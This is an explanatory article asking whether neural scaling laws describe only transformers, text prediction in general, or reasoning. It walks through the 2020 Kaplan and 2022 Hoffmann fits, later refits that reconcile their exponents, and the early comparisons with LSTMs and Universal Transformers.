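# Do neural scaling laws describe reasoning in general or only transformers?

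## What a scaling law measures and what the dispute is about

A neural scaling law is an equation that predicts a neural network's error from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. For language models, this is the error in predicting text. The two best-known laws date from 2020 and 2022 and were fitted almost entirely to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models since 2018.

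People often cite these equations to support a much broader claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 fit, describes scaling laws as the finding that more training gives "smoothly better results on a range of cognitive tasks, across the board". At the Council on Foreign Relations, he used "scaling laws" and "the scaling hypothesis" as names for this same idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, citing scaling laws as support.

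In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, proposing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a measure of text-prediction error could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training. But the measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

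### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text.

The loss is the average surprise, where the surprise at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 nats, 1/10 gives 2.30, and 1/100 gives 4.61. Researchers average this over a large body of text, normally text that the model did not see in training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4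 equally likely tokens.

Every token has the same weight in this average, so a misplaced comma can raise it as much as a wrong digit at the end of a long sum. The average also depends on the choice of text and how it is split into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) warns that some constants in its equations have no fundamental meaning for this reason, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) raises the same problem for comparisons between companies. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but it measured both on its own internal code, so the figures are not comparable with a loss on web pages.

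Researchers measure scale by the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C), counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a transformer, C is about 6ND, because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure computes how to correct it. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

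### Transformers, LSTMs and state-space models

None of these quantities says anything about the architecture, the design of the network as distinct from its size. Three designs matter most here.

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw directly on earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content. A transformer can thus retrieve a name from a thousand tokens back without carrying it through every token in between. But the work of comparing positions grows quickly with the length of the text.

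An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size state after each. Small learned functions called gates set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much of the state to output. The network can use earlier text only through what the state retains. Each update depends on the one before it, so training on long texts is slow.

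State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba, also keep a running state of fixed size. Their update rule is simpler than the LSTM's and linear in the state, so hardware can process a whole training text in parallel. They therefore have the LSTM's memory bottleneck but train faster.

### The shape of the curve

The usual form of a scaling law is a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = E + A/x^a

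Here L is the loss and x is whichever measure of scale the researchers vary. E is the irreducible loss. Many words could follow "she opened the door and saw a", and even a perfect model could not reliably predict which one the writer chose. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states formally that the remaining uncertainty about the next token, given the earlier ones, is a property of the text's distribution and not of the model. The other term, A/x^a, is the reducible loss, where A sets its level and a sets how fast it falls as x grows.

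In practice, researchers estimate E by fitting a curve, and treating the fitted value as the true floor requires an assumption. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that an infinitely large transformer could reproduce the data distribution exactly. If some architecture can't do this, its curve will flatten out above the floor, and the fitted E will partly reflect the network's limits. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of E for natural language, and OpenAI still listed the floor as unknown in 2026.

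An invented example shows how the pieces behave. Suppose E is 1.5 nats and a baseline network has a reducible loss of 2/x^0.3, where x is training compute in units of some small first run. The total loss is 3.5 at x = 1, about 2.5 at x = 10, about 2.0 at x = 100 and about 1.75 at x = 1,000. Progress seems to be petering out. But after subtracting E, what remains is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25: each tenfold increase in compute halves it. Taking logarithms gives

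log(L − E) = log A − a log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. That is why scaling laws appear as straight lines on log-log axes, where each step along an axis is a multiplication. It is also why the choice of E matters, since subtracting the wrong constant bends the line.

Now suppose that two other networks learn from the same text. One has half the baseline's coefficient, the other a larger exponent. The reducible losses are:

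| Compute x | Baseline, 2/x^0.3 | Half the coefficient, 1/x^0.3 | Larger exponent, 2/x^0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 0.501 | 0.796 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.251 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.252 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

Halving the coefficient moves the line down without tilting it, so the baseline needs about ten times the compute to catch up at every scale. Raising the exponent makes the line steeper, so the advantage grows with scale, from a factor of ten at x = 1,000 to a factor of a hundred at x = 1,000,000. The two improved networks have the same loss at x = 1,000, so a test at that scale alone can't show which one has the lower coefficient and which has the higher exponent. Even over a short range of scales, a small difference in slope is hard to detect, although its effect becomes very large over a long range.

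A new architecture's effect on a forecast depends on this distinction. Willison, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes Amodei's view that improvements such as tweaks to the transformer typically "shift the curve", which in the example is a change of coefficient. A forecaster who accepts this view can keep the old slope and adjust the level, but an architecture with a different exponent would need a new forecast.

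### Three readings

Whether scaling laws depend on the architecture and whether they describe anything besides text prediction are separate questions. Discussions tend to combine them by offering only two options, that the laws are a fact about transformers or that they are a fact about reasoning in general. This leaves out the view that the laws don't depend on the architecture but describe only text prediction.

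On the transformer-only reading, the fitted laws describe transformers and don't justify conclusions about other designs. The simplest argument for this reading is that most of the evidence comes from transformers. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveyed more than 50 studies, found that most concerned transformers of the kind used for text generation, and concluded that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. A well-tuned LSTM or state-space model trained on the same text would support this reading if its loss fell with a clearly different exponent, followed no power law, or flattened out early. The same exponent over a wide range of scale would count against it.

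The text-prediction reading takes the laws to describe how any capable network learns to predict a given body of text. If so, the exponent should stay the same when researchers change only the architecture, and shift when they change only the text. The opposite pattern would refute this reading. Some recent theory supports it, including *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which treats text as a collection of learnable patterns, a few very common and most rare, and derives the power law from that distribution. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted an equation that gives some support to both sides. They say its constant should correspond to the entropy of natural text, while the term that shrinks with N is the shortfall of "a perfectly trained transformer".

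This reading depends on how "capable" is defined. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones. This could be a counterexample, or it could mean that the LSTMs were not capable networks. If every architecture that departs from the law is judged not capable, no result could disprove the reading. Capability needs a test that is independent of the scaling curve, such as whether the network can use information from anywhere in the passage.

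The general-reasoning reading makes the broadest claim, that scaling laws describe how reasoning capability grows with scale in any system. Reasoning capability here means success, as measured by a named test, on tasks that take several dependent steps. The reading gains support if test scores rise predictably with scale across different architectures and training methods, including on problems unlike anything in the training text. It loses support if systems with the same loss reason very differently, or if reasoning improves a great deal while the loss stays the same.

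Pachocki concedes a case of the latter kind: letting a model write out its reasoning raises its capability drastically without lowering its perplexity. His picture of AI development could explain this, since it holds that the first stage of training creates latent capabilities and later techniques bring them out. That position is coherent, but it makes the reading harder to test, because a low-loss model that reasons badly may lack the capability, or its developers may not yet have found how to elicit it.

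Omitting the middle position distorts arguments in both directions. If state-space models followed the transformer's curve exactly, that would be strong evidence against the transformer-only reading, but it would not show that the laws describe reasoning in general, because it would concern only text prediction. Conversely, a finding that loss is a poor guide to reasoning would not show that the equations are peculiar to transformers. Kaplan and colleagues left both matters open in 2020. They did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language and which were universal, and they called for research into whether a lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks.

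### Four steps from a fit to a forecast

A forecaster must take up to four steps to get from a fitted curve to a prediction about reasoning, and each step needs its own evidence.

The forecaster first extrapolates to a larger scale, keeping the architecture, kind of data and training recipe the same. In the invented example, the forecaster measures the baseline from x = 1 to x = 1,000 and predicts its value at x = 1,000,000. This works only if the exponent holds outside the measured range and the estimate of E is good enough that the line does not bend.

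The next step is to apply the law to another architecture. "The same law" could mean the same exponent, or the same exponent and coefficient, and whether the law carries over can depend on what x counts. For example, a looped model applies the same layers several times, so it does more computation per parameter. It can look better than an ordinary transformer when plotted against parameters (N) but lose that advantage when plotted against compute (C). This step is necessary for claims about all AI systems, but not for forecasts that assume transformers will remain dominant.

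The forecaster then needs a second equation to convert loss, in nats per token, into task performance, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. The scaling law does not supply this equation. The same 0.01-nat fall in average loss could come from slightly better guesses at punctuation everywhere or from much better guesses at the few tokens on which a proof depends. Altman's logarithmic law of intelligence also requires a conversion, because the fitted laws are power laws for loss. His list of resources also includes the computation a model uses when it answers, but the 2020 and 2022 equations have no variable for it.

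Finally, the forecaster has to infer general reasoning ability from task scores. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on computer-generated mathematics problems, which they described as requiring a degree of reasoning ability, and again found a power law plus a constant. How far this result extends to planning an experiment or finding the flaw in a legal argument depends on how strongly success on one kind of problem correlates with success on the others. There is no single agreed measure of reasoning, and the available tests stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. OpenAI notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period. A forecast that covers several generations of models therefore has to link scores on tests that were never in use at the same time.

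## What Kaplan et al. fitted in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues published their study through OpenAI on 23 January 2020. They trained language models of very different sizes, recorded the loss of each, and looked for equations that would predict it. Their largest models were about as big as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

### The training runs

Almost all the networks were decoder-only transformers, which predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. The training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked on Reddit. Kaplan and colleagues included a page only if its link had a score of at least three, which they took as a rough sign that people found it interesting or useful.

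The dataset held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. Kaplan et al. held out 660 million tokens for testing, and for some experiments they cut the training data to as little as 22 million tokens. Most runs used passages of 1,024 tokens, and the reported loss is usually the average over all positions in the passage. A standard run used 512 passages in each of 250,000 updates, which is about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset.

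The parameter counts leave out embeddings, the tables that turn each token and each position into a list of numbers. In an ordinary transformer, the remaining parameters come to about 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of that list. Leaving out the tables greatly changes the count for small networks. With one layer and a width of 8, the formula gives 768 parameters, while the table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would add about 400,000. When Kaplan and colleagues included embeddings, depth seemed to have a strong effect on the loss. When they excluded embeddings, networks of different depths fell onto a single line, except for those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

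At a given parameter count, a transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a GPT-2-sized network with 48 narrower ones. The abstract therefore lists width and depth among the "architectural details" with minimal effects. Every network in this comparison was a transformer, with changes to the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads, so the result doesn't show that architecture in general is unimportant.

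### Three equations for the loss

Each of the basic laws describes the loss when a single quantity is the bottleneck:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

For the first law, Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes until they had nearly stopped improving, with enough data that its quantity did not limit performance. For the second, they trained one transformer size, about 700 million parameters, on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling.

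The compute law gives the lowest loss for each compute budget, assuming the best choice of model size. Kaplan et al. had to adjust it because they had trained at a fixed batch size (the amount of text per update), which was not always the most efficient one. They estimated the least compute that each result would have required with small batches. The exponent was 0.057 for the compute they actually used and 0.050 for the adjusted figure. They recommend the adjusted version for predictions.

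To see how the first equation works, take a model with one billion parameters. Dividing 8.8 × 10^13 by 10^9 gives 88,000, and 88,000^0.076 is about 2.38 nats per token. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which brings it down to about 2.25. The next doubling multiplies it by 0.95 again. The other exponents work in the same way:

| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
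|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | loss × 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | 0.095 | loss × 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C | 0.050 | loss × 0.97 | about 1 million times |

The large constants, which depend on the tokenization, are the scales at which each equation would give a loss of exactly 1 nat.

The three equations are pure power laws for the total loss, with no term for irreducible loss. Under them, the loss would reach zero at infinite scale, which Kaplan and colleagues knew to be impossible for natural language. They left the term out because they saw no sign of the curves flattening and assumed the irreducible loss was far below any loss they had reached. That assumption is slightly at odds with their own later guess of 1.7 nats for the irreducible loss, since their equation gives about 2.3 nats for their largest networks.

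The omission also affects what the exponents mean. In the invented example with a floor of 1.5 nats, the reducible loss had an exponent of 0.3. At x = 100, only a quarter of the total loss is reducible, so the total falls with a local exponent of about 0.075. A difference between one network's exponent for total loss and another's for reducible loss is therefore not enough to show that the networks learn at different rates.

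Power laws matched the data much better than alternatives such as logarithms. The fits for N and C exclude one-layer networks and the largest networks that had not finished training, but Kaplan and colleagues report that including them barely changed the constants for N. The fits cover about six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in adjusted compute, but little more than two in dataset size.

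### Parameters and data together

A real training run has limits on both model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one equation:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, slightly different from those in the separate fits. The second term disappears if data is unlimited, leaving the law for N, and the first disappears if model size is unlimited, leaving the law for D.

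Between those extremes, model size and dataset size each limit the benefit of increasing the other. For a billion-parameter model, the equation gives a loss of about 2.32 nats with unlimited data, 2.37 with 22 billion tokens and 2.62 with 2.2 billion. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss from 2.32 to 2.20 with unlimited data, but only from 2.62 to 2.59 with 2.2 billion tokens, because the larger network has too little text to learn from. To keep the penalty from limited data constant, the dataset has to grow roughly as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

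Kaplan and colleagues wanted this equation to reduce to the two simpler laws and to keep the same form under a change of tokenization, which should rescale the whole loss. They also assumed that, for very large datasets, the penalty for limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/D, as statistical noise does. They admit that this assumption has much weaker support, and they mention a more symmetric alternative. They did not derive the equation from a theory of learning, and its main support was that it fitted the data well. It failed only for the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens, where a full pass through the text took just 40 updates.

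Later tests of Kaplan's form have given mixed results. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) refitted it to runs that shared one ratio of tokens to parameters, then used it to predict runs at other ratios. The average R², the share of variation that the equation explained, was 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the form that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, which has separate terms for N and D. The lower score came from biased predictions, and part of the bias came from fits in which the software never moved two of the constants from their starting values. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Kaplan's way of coupling N and D but uses the 2022 exponents, and it gets smaller errors than the 2022 form on most of its extrapolation tests. The idea that parameters and data limit each other has therefore held up better than Kaplan's particular equation.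 These results also show that a good fit inside the measured range is not enough to determine which equation to extrapolate.

### Spending a compute budget

Another equation describes how the loss falls during training. With S as the number of updates, adjusted for batch size, and with ample data, it is

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term depends on the size of the network and the second on how long it has trained. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger network gets fewer updates, so some intermediate size gives the lowest loss. From these terms, Kaplan and colleagues predicted that the lowest loss would fall with compute with an exponent of 0.052 to 0.054, and they directly measured an exponent of 0.050. This comparison tests the equations, since the measured exponent could have been different.

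For a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about five times larger, train it on less than twice as much text, and stop while the loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. This was the paper's most practical advice, but later researchers corrected it in favour of more data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the 0.73 exponent to the use of small networks and the exclusion of embeddings from the parameter count.

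Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations could not all hold at ever larger scales. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the data law implies that the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two curves eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They estimated that the crossing occurs at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token, with the first three figures uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

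Kaplan et al. offered two descriptions of what might happen at the crossing. It could be where "Transformer language models reach maximal performance", which is a claim about an architecture. Or the models could have extracted all the reliable information in natural language data by that point, which is a claim about text and would make 1.7 nats an estimate of the irreducible loss. The experiments gave no way to choose between the two. The crossing also depends on the slow growth of data, so the later correction weakens the case for putting any limit there.

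### LSTMs and Universal Transformers

One of the study's two comparisons with other designs used LSTMs, trained on the same text and with the same context length as the transformers. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the passage but worse on later ones. Most positions in a 1,024-token passage are late ones, so this gap has a large effect on the average loss.

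This is what one would expect from a network that has to store all its information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Transformers kept improving with more context. For a given transformer, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the token's position, and faster for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this may reflect long-range correlations in language, or may be a more general feature of the architecture and training method.

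The tie on early tokens is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. Kaplan and colleagues also trained some transformers on passages of only 8 tokens, and even fairly small ones beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those positions. Early-token loss therefore depends partly on what else a network has to learn. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text might do well on early tokens for a similar reason, although the study did not test this.

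The second comparison was with Universal Transformers, a 2018 design that applies the same layers repeatedly. These networks did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters and slightly worse with the same amount of compute. The relation C ≈ 6ND does not hold for them, or for modern looped models, because both reuse layers. The differences were small. Kaplan and colleagues put the random variation between training runs at about 0.02 nats in one place and 0.05 in another, so a slight gap between two single runs could be chance.

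Neither comparison produced a scaling law for another architecture. The paper's summary lists exponents and constants for transformers only. The paper reports no fitted exponent for LSTMs, no series of LSTMs trained on shrinking datasets, and no estimate of the best LSTM for each compute budget, so it gives no forecast of the gap at larger scales. Other researchers later fitted scaling curves to LSTMs to estimate that gap.

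### Performance on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues trained all of the networks on WebText2 but also tested them on Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a broad scrape of the web) and two collections of books. As the networks grew, their loss on these texts fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2. The gap was small and grew only very slowly with network size.

The match held during training as well. When a large network partway through training had the same loss on WebText2 as a smaller one that had finished, the two also had about the same loss on books or Wikipedia. Depth made no difference either, apart from one 12-layer network that overfitted one of the book collections. The researchers could therefore predict a transformer's loss on the other texts almost entirely from its loss on the training distribution.

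This is good evidence that the models were learning more than the quirks of Reddit links, and it is an early example of what later researchers called a loss-to-loss law. But it gives only limited support to the text-prediction reading, because neither the training text nor the architecture changed. The result left open whether an LSTM and a transformer with equal loss on WebText2 would also have equal loss on Wikipedia. The tests also measured only text prediction, and a model could predict the words of a mathematics book somewhat better without becoming any better at solving the exercises.

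### What the authors said about scope

People who think the laws describe reasoning in general can find support in the paper. In the introduction, Kaplan and colleagues justify studying language partly by saying that "the vast majority of reasoning tasks can be efficiently expressed and evaluated in language". In the discussion, they compare their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without reference to most details of its molecules. They also thought it natural to conjecture that similar relations would hold for images, audio and video.

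The remark about reasoning tasks gives a reason to study language, but it does not connect the loss to reasoning. Although a proof can be written in words, the average loss does not measure whether a model can find one.

The gas analogy fits part of the evidence well. For a given number of parameters, N, a transformer's width, depth and number of attention heads had little effect on its loss, much as the details of molecules have little effect on the pressure of a dilute gas. Extending the analogy to all architectures would require showing that other kinds of network obey the same equation. The LSTM, the only clearly different design in the study, did noticeably worse than the transformer on later tokens.

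Kaplan and colleagues left open which of their results were universal and whether a lower loss improves performance on language tasks. They also warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in ability, just as one cannot tell from an economy's steady growth which technologies are driving it. Writing for OpenAI in 2026, Pachocki similarly conceded that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

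An appendix lists further caveats, and the first is probably the most important for anyone extrapolating the curves. The researchers had no solid theory of why any of the laws held, and found the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Without a theory, they wrote, it was difficult to say when the laws could be trusted. They also had not tried to improve regularization, the methods that keep a network from memorizing a small dataset, and they might have neglected to tune some important training setting. Their compute estimate left out the part of attention's computation that grows with context length, which becomes significant when the context is long relative to the width of the network.

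Kaplan et al. fitted every exponent to the loss on human-written text and used no test of reasoning. Henighan and colleagues took up the conjecture about other domains in October 2020. Besides their result for mathematics problems, they found a power law plus a constant for images, video, and paired images and text, as well as regular improvement on mathematics problems outside the range of the training data. The laws now covered many more kinds of data, though the networks were again all transformers. The study also provided early evidence that loss can be a poor measure of ability. When the researchers retrained their image-generating models to classify pictures, classification errors kept falling smoothly with model size even where the loss on generating images had begun to level off.

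## What Hoffmann et al. fitted in 2022, and why the two laws differ

By early 2022 the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but developers had trained most of them on only about 300 billion tokens. This was broadly in line with Kaplan et al.'s advice to spend extra compute mainly on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same tradeoff with larger networks and found instead that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

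### Over 400 runs and three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. Most of the networks in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

Hoffmann et al. estimated the compute-optimal split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the optimum. Third, they fitted a single equation to the final losses of all the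 runs and calculated the optimum from it.

Hoffmann et al. modelled the best model size as growing with compute C as C^a. They estimated a as 0.50 from the training curves, 0.49 from the valleys of the fixed-compute curves and 0.46 from the fitted loss equation. The best amount of data grows with exponent 1 − a, which is also about 0.5. Kaplan et al. had 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data. For 100 times the compute, Hoffmann's exponents imply a model about 10 times larger trained on about 10 times as much text, while Kaplan's imply a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much.

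Hoffmann et al. compared the two laws at 10^21 FLOP. They trained one network at the size Kaplan's law recommended, about 4.7 billion parameters, and one at the size their own law recommended, about 2.8 billion, keeping the ratio of depth to width the same. The smaller network finished with the lower loss. They repeated the valley method on two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 for C4, a filtered web scrape, and 0.53 for computer code.

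### The equation and the best split

The equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with fitted values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It differs from Kaplan's in having a floor, E, and in treating the two shortages separately: too little data costs a small network as many nats as it costs a large one.

Hoffmann and colleagues motivate the three terms by splitting the loss into parts. The first, E, is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor would have. The second is the additional loss of "a perfectly trained transformer" with N parameters, meaning the one with the lowest loss on the full distribution of text among all transformers of that size. The third is the further loss that results from training the network with a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text.

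So only the first term is a property of text alone. The second depends by definition on the architecture, so an LSTM would need its own set of functions and might have a different A and α. The third depends on the optimizer as well as the data. Other architectures would not necessarily have different constants, since two sets of functions could approach the same text at the same rate. But Hoffmann et al. clearly do not regard the exponents as fixed by language. They compare them with the exponent of 1/2 that theory suggests for simpler cases, and say that future models and training approaches should try to raise them.

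The compute-optimal split follows from the equation in a few steps. Since C is about 6ND, a fixed budget means D = C/(6N), which gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the size term multiplied by its exponent equals the data term multiplied by its exponent. A 1% increase in parameters saves as much loss as the matching 1% cut in data costs. Solving for N and D gives

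N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The compute-optimal exponent for model size, β/(α+β), depends only on the ratio of α to β. It would be 0.5 both for networks with α = β = 0.2 and for networks with α = β = 0.5, although the second group would learn far faster. If two architectures have the same optimal split of compute between model size and data, that is therefore weak evidence that they follow the same law. The speed of learning depends on αβ/(α+β), the exponent of the reducible loss in compute when the split is optimal. With the 2022 constants it is about 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

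### Why Kaplan et al. found 0.73

Both groups trained transformers on English text, mostly from the web, so neither architecture nor language is an obvious explanation for the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments made to a network in training, and developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan et al. had used one long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were, because a loss recorded early in training was higher than the same network could have reached with a schedule matched to the shorter run.

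Two studies from 2024 found that the schedule explains little of the gap. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song calculated how much of the gap comes from leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. They estimated that a network with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. A network with 1 million non-embedding parameters then has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million, so the total grows only 3.5-fold when the non-embedding count grows tenfold. In a network with a billion parameters, embeddings add only about 5%, so the distortion from leaving them out nearly disappears.

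Pearce and Song then assumed the 2022 equation was correct and used it to simulate training curves for 20 networks in Kaplan's size range. When they analysed the curves with embeddings left out, they got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. The underlying relationship is not a power law at these sizes, but a straight line fits it closely enough that it looks like one. They also trained five real networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Without a floor in the equation, the same simulation gives an exponent for loss against compute of 0.066 to 0.069, near the 0.057 that Kaplan et al. reported before their batch-size adjustment.

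In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan et al.'s setup with transformers of 5 to 901 million parameters on two web datasets, then changed one factor at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They started from the original exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan et al. had lowered to 0.73 by estimating the effect of smaller batches.

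| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small networks | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Three of Kaplan's choices tilted the fitted line because they hampered the training of small networks or undercounted their compute more than they did for large ones. Kaplan's compute count omitted the output layer, which turns a network's final internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than small networks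 on small budgets should have trained in total. Kaplan's large fixed batches also left these networks with only a few hundred updates.

Pearce and Song get from 0.50 to about 0.74 by changing only how parameters are counted, but Porian et al. think this misses the warmup problem, because the exponent to explain is the original 0.88. Porian et al. tuned their settings with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's law recommends, so the tuning could have favoured the answer they got. Their own check suggests this effect was small. Either way, parameter counts and training settings moved the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.50 without any change of architecture or data. A difference of that size between a transformer and some other network, each measured by a different group, could easily have the same kind of cause.

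### A refit of the 2022 data

The constants in Hoffmann's equation were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. They read each loss from the colour of its dot, to within about 0.01 nats. They then fitted the same equation and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Rounding caused part of the problem. Hoffmann et al. fitted β = 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that the fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the size exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate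 that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, in line with the other two methods. At the scale of DeepMind's final model, the original equation gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the training curves and the valleys gave about 20. The refitted equation also gives about 20, but with a lot of uncertainty; at 10^26 FLOP, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40.

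The fitted floor, E, rose by 0.12 nats between the two fits, although both describe the same text and almost the same runs. It therefore depends heavily on the other four constants. Including five outlying runs that Besiroglu et al. had dropped raises it again, to 1.89.

### Small networks need hundreds of tries

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws hold even for tiny transformers if they are tuned very thoroughly. They fitted Hoffmann's form to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on networks of up to 268 million. Across fits, they varied how many random combinations of training settings they tried at each scale before keeping the best.

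With 4 combinations of settings, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were too noisy for a reliable fit. The law emerged with 64 but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it predicted the larger networks accurately. Small networks need more tries because fewer of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

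Lourie and colleagues also report that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is probably compatible with Pearce and Song's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because Lourie et al. looked at how well a fit describes the loss, while Pearce and Song looked at how the best model size grows with compute. A fit can get the loss nearly right and the split of compute between model size and data quite wrong, because at a fixed budget the loss changes little near the best model size.

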